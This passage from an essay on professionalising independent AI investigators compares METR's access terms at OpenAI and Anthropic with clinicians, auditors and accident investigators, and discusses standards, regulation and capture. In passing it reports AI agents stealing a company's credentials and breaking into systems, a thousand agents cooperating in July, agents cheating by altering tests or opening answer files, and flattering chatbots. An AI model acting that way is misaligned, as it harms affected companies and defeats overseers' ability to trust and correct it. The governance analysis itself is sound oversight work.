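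The investigators had disclosed most of these limits themselves. They reply that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked, and that nobody could have analysed so much material by hand in the time available. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

They also admit they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This strongly supports the critics' case, since an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to consider how other companies would react. Cotra agrees with the critics that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer.

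### Better terms at Anthropic

Companies' terms changed quickly after the summer's incidents. The table compares three of METR's engagements.

| Engagement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026 | six days on site, with data and interviews supplied by OpenAI | could remove non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report, published in October | the internal version of the report | could block or redact the review, but did neither |
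| Staff placed inside Anthropic, announced in October | company laptops, office space and internal tools | cannot block publication, but can redact in categories agreed in advance |

The middle row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. For METR's investigation of the break-ins by Claude models, Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period, and interviews in which staff may share confidential information. These terms correct several faults in the OpenAI arrangement.

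Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the newest terms, under which six METR employees work inside the company. According to a Ukrainian report on the agreement (Sizov, 2026), Anthropic may redact information including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A company can still withhold much of the evidence behind an outside assessment, as an early case shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators were free to say so, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. They also disagreed with the company publicly in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"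 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They accept that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can see that the experts disagree, but they cannot weigh the missing evidence themselves.

A reviewer can at least check the reasons given for redactions. In its review of a risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five of them. It found that one passage removed to protect intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.

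Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last point is the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those examiners.

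Access alone does not make an examination good. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### Clinicians, auditors and accident investigators

Older professions have dealt with these problems in different ways. The table compares the usual arrangements.

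| | Licensed clinician | Paid auditor | Public accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | the patient, an insurer or the state | the company under audit | taxpayers |
| Who grants access | the patient | the company, under legal duties | the law |
| Who publishes | usually nobody, because records are confidential | the company, with the auditor's opinion | the investigating agency |
| Who is liable | the clinician or employer, for negligence | the audit firm, to the company and sometimes to investors | seldom the agency; courts decide separately who pays for the accident |
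| A failure | children's heart surgery in Bristol | Enron | two Boeing 737 crashes |

Model clinicians would need to publish how often their corrections work as well as hold a licence, because a licence shows only what somebody could do when they obtained it. The surgeons who operated on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England were fully qualified, but a public inquiry estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under the age of one died there after heart surgery than at a typical unit. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, had collected figures and warned colleagues.

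The American energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts in 2000, and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that greatly overstated Enron's profits, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. An evaluator that also sells consulting or training data to a developer would have the same conflict of interest.

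Independent investigators can still fail to find the cause of an accident. In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board, and the US National Transportation Safety Board could not establish why. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. In 1999 the board concluded that the second aircraft's rudder had probably moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command, and in 2001 it attributed the first crash to the same fault. The board could revise its earlier finding because it had kept the evidence and had the authority to reopen the case.

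Accident investigation is the best approach for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the company under investigation would not choose the investigators or the questions. Investigating every flattering chatbot this way would be too slow and expensive. Clinicians inside the company could handle those cases, with outside auditors checking a sample of their work.

### What a professional standard would have to settle

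A standard should specify how much evidence each kind of claim needs. It could require investigators to run replays before naming a trigger, and to compare training runs before attributing the behaviour to training. Under such a rule, Wijk and colleagues' account of the agents' motives would count as well supported but untested.

Emergency action needs much less evidence. Suppose pausing a test costs $10,000 and failing to stop an attack costs $1 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. On these figures, the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June should have paused the test unless they were more than 99% sure it was harmless.

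Rules on conflicts of interest would have to cover more than fees. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free access to a company's models is a smaller problem than a salary, but it can still leave investigators dependent on the company's tools. A standard could also require investigators to disclose close personal relationships and job offers, and to decline cases that involve a partner or a recent employer. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced in 2025 that it would help its clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the model's reputation.

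METR's recent practice is a good start on protecting confidentiality. The company and the investigator agree in advance on what the company may remove, and the investigator says whether the conclusions depend on the removed material. When the two disagree, an outside arbiter could read the disputed passage and decide.

Some dangers should override confidentiality. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a woman, later identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim. An investigator who finds that an agent has stolen a company's passwords should likewise be free to warn the company at once. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found Hugging Face's credentials among the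 agents' files, but a duty to warn should not depend on the developer's cooperation.

The profession also needs a procedure for correcting wrong diagnoses. Investigators could date each version of a report, explain what changed and notify everyone who had acted on an earlier version. Developers would have to keep the model's weights and transcripts for a fixed period so that someone could repeat the investigation.

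### What standards bodies and governments provide

Existing international standards mostly concern management. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the firms that certify organisations against it. A company could meet ISO/IEC 42001 without employing anyone able to trace a fault to its cause.

The European Union has gone further on access. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to do the evaluations, who must be independent of AI providers. This is the closest thing to a legal role for a model clinician. The role may not cover incidents during internal tests, which some lawyers argue fall under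 the Act's research exemption.

American companies have mostly made promises about access. According to Anthropic, they pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals before Congress in December 2026, each of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much like bank examiners. None of the three is law, so American investigators still need companies to grant them access.

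### The case against professionalising now

A profession could fix its categories before anyone understands the faults. Cotra complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Early in 2026, the typical published case of cheating involved a single agent that altered a test or opened an answer file. A manual based on such cases would not have covered the thousand agents that cooperated in July. The best response is to standardise the evidence that investigators publish and leave the list of disorders open. Psychiatry's experience supports this, since shared criteria made its categories more reliable without making them valid.

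Licensing could also exclude people who find what professionals miss. Volunteers and outside researchers discovered the agents on the German wiki and on urlquery.net, and a rule allowing only licensed clinicians to investigate would have made their work illegal. Larson's history suggests that established practitioners would be tempted to write such a rule, because it would raise their pay. A licence could instead be required only for seeing confidential weights and transcripts, while anyone remained free to study public evidence and publish a diagnosis.

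A professional's signature may also reassure people without making models safer. Andersen's approval falsely reassured Enron's investors, and Jackson and Ford's complaint about the Hugging Face investigation suggests how the same could happen with AI. A company could invite respected investigators, limit their questions and cite their visit as proof of openness. Investigators can reduce this risk by stating early in a report what they did not examine, as Wijk and colleagues did, but journalists and customers may still remember only that independent investigators were involved.

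The hardest problem is capture by employers. A handful of companies own the most important models, pay the highest salaries and decide who gets access, so a clinician who offends two or three of them may have little work left. A code of ethics would not change that. Governments could weaken the companies' hold by assigning investigators to cases and paying them from a levy on the companies. The board that Congress created after Enron to oversee auditors similarly gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. But a levy would not create more experts, and many of the people qualified to investigate a developer would still have worked for one or hope to do so.
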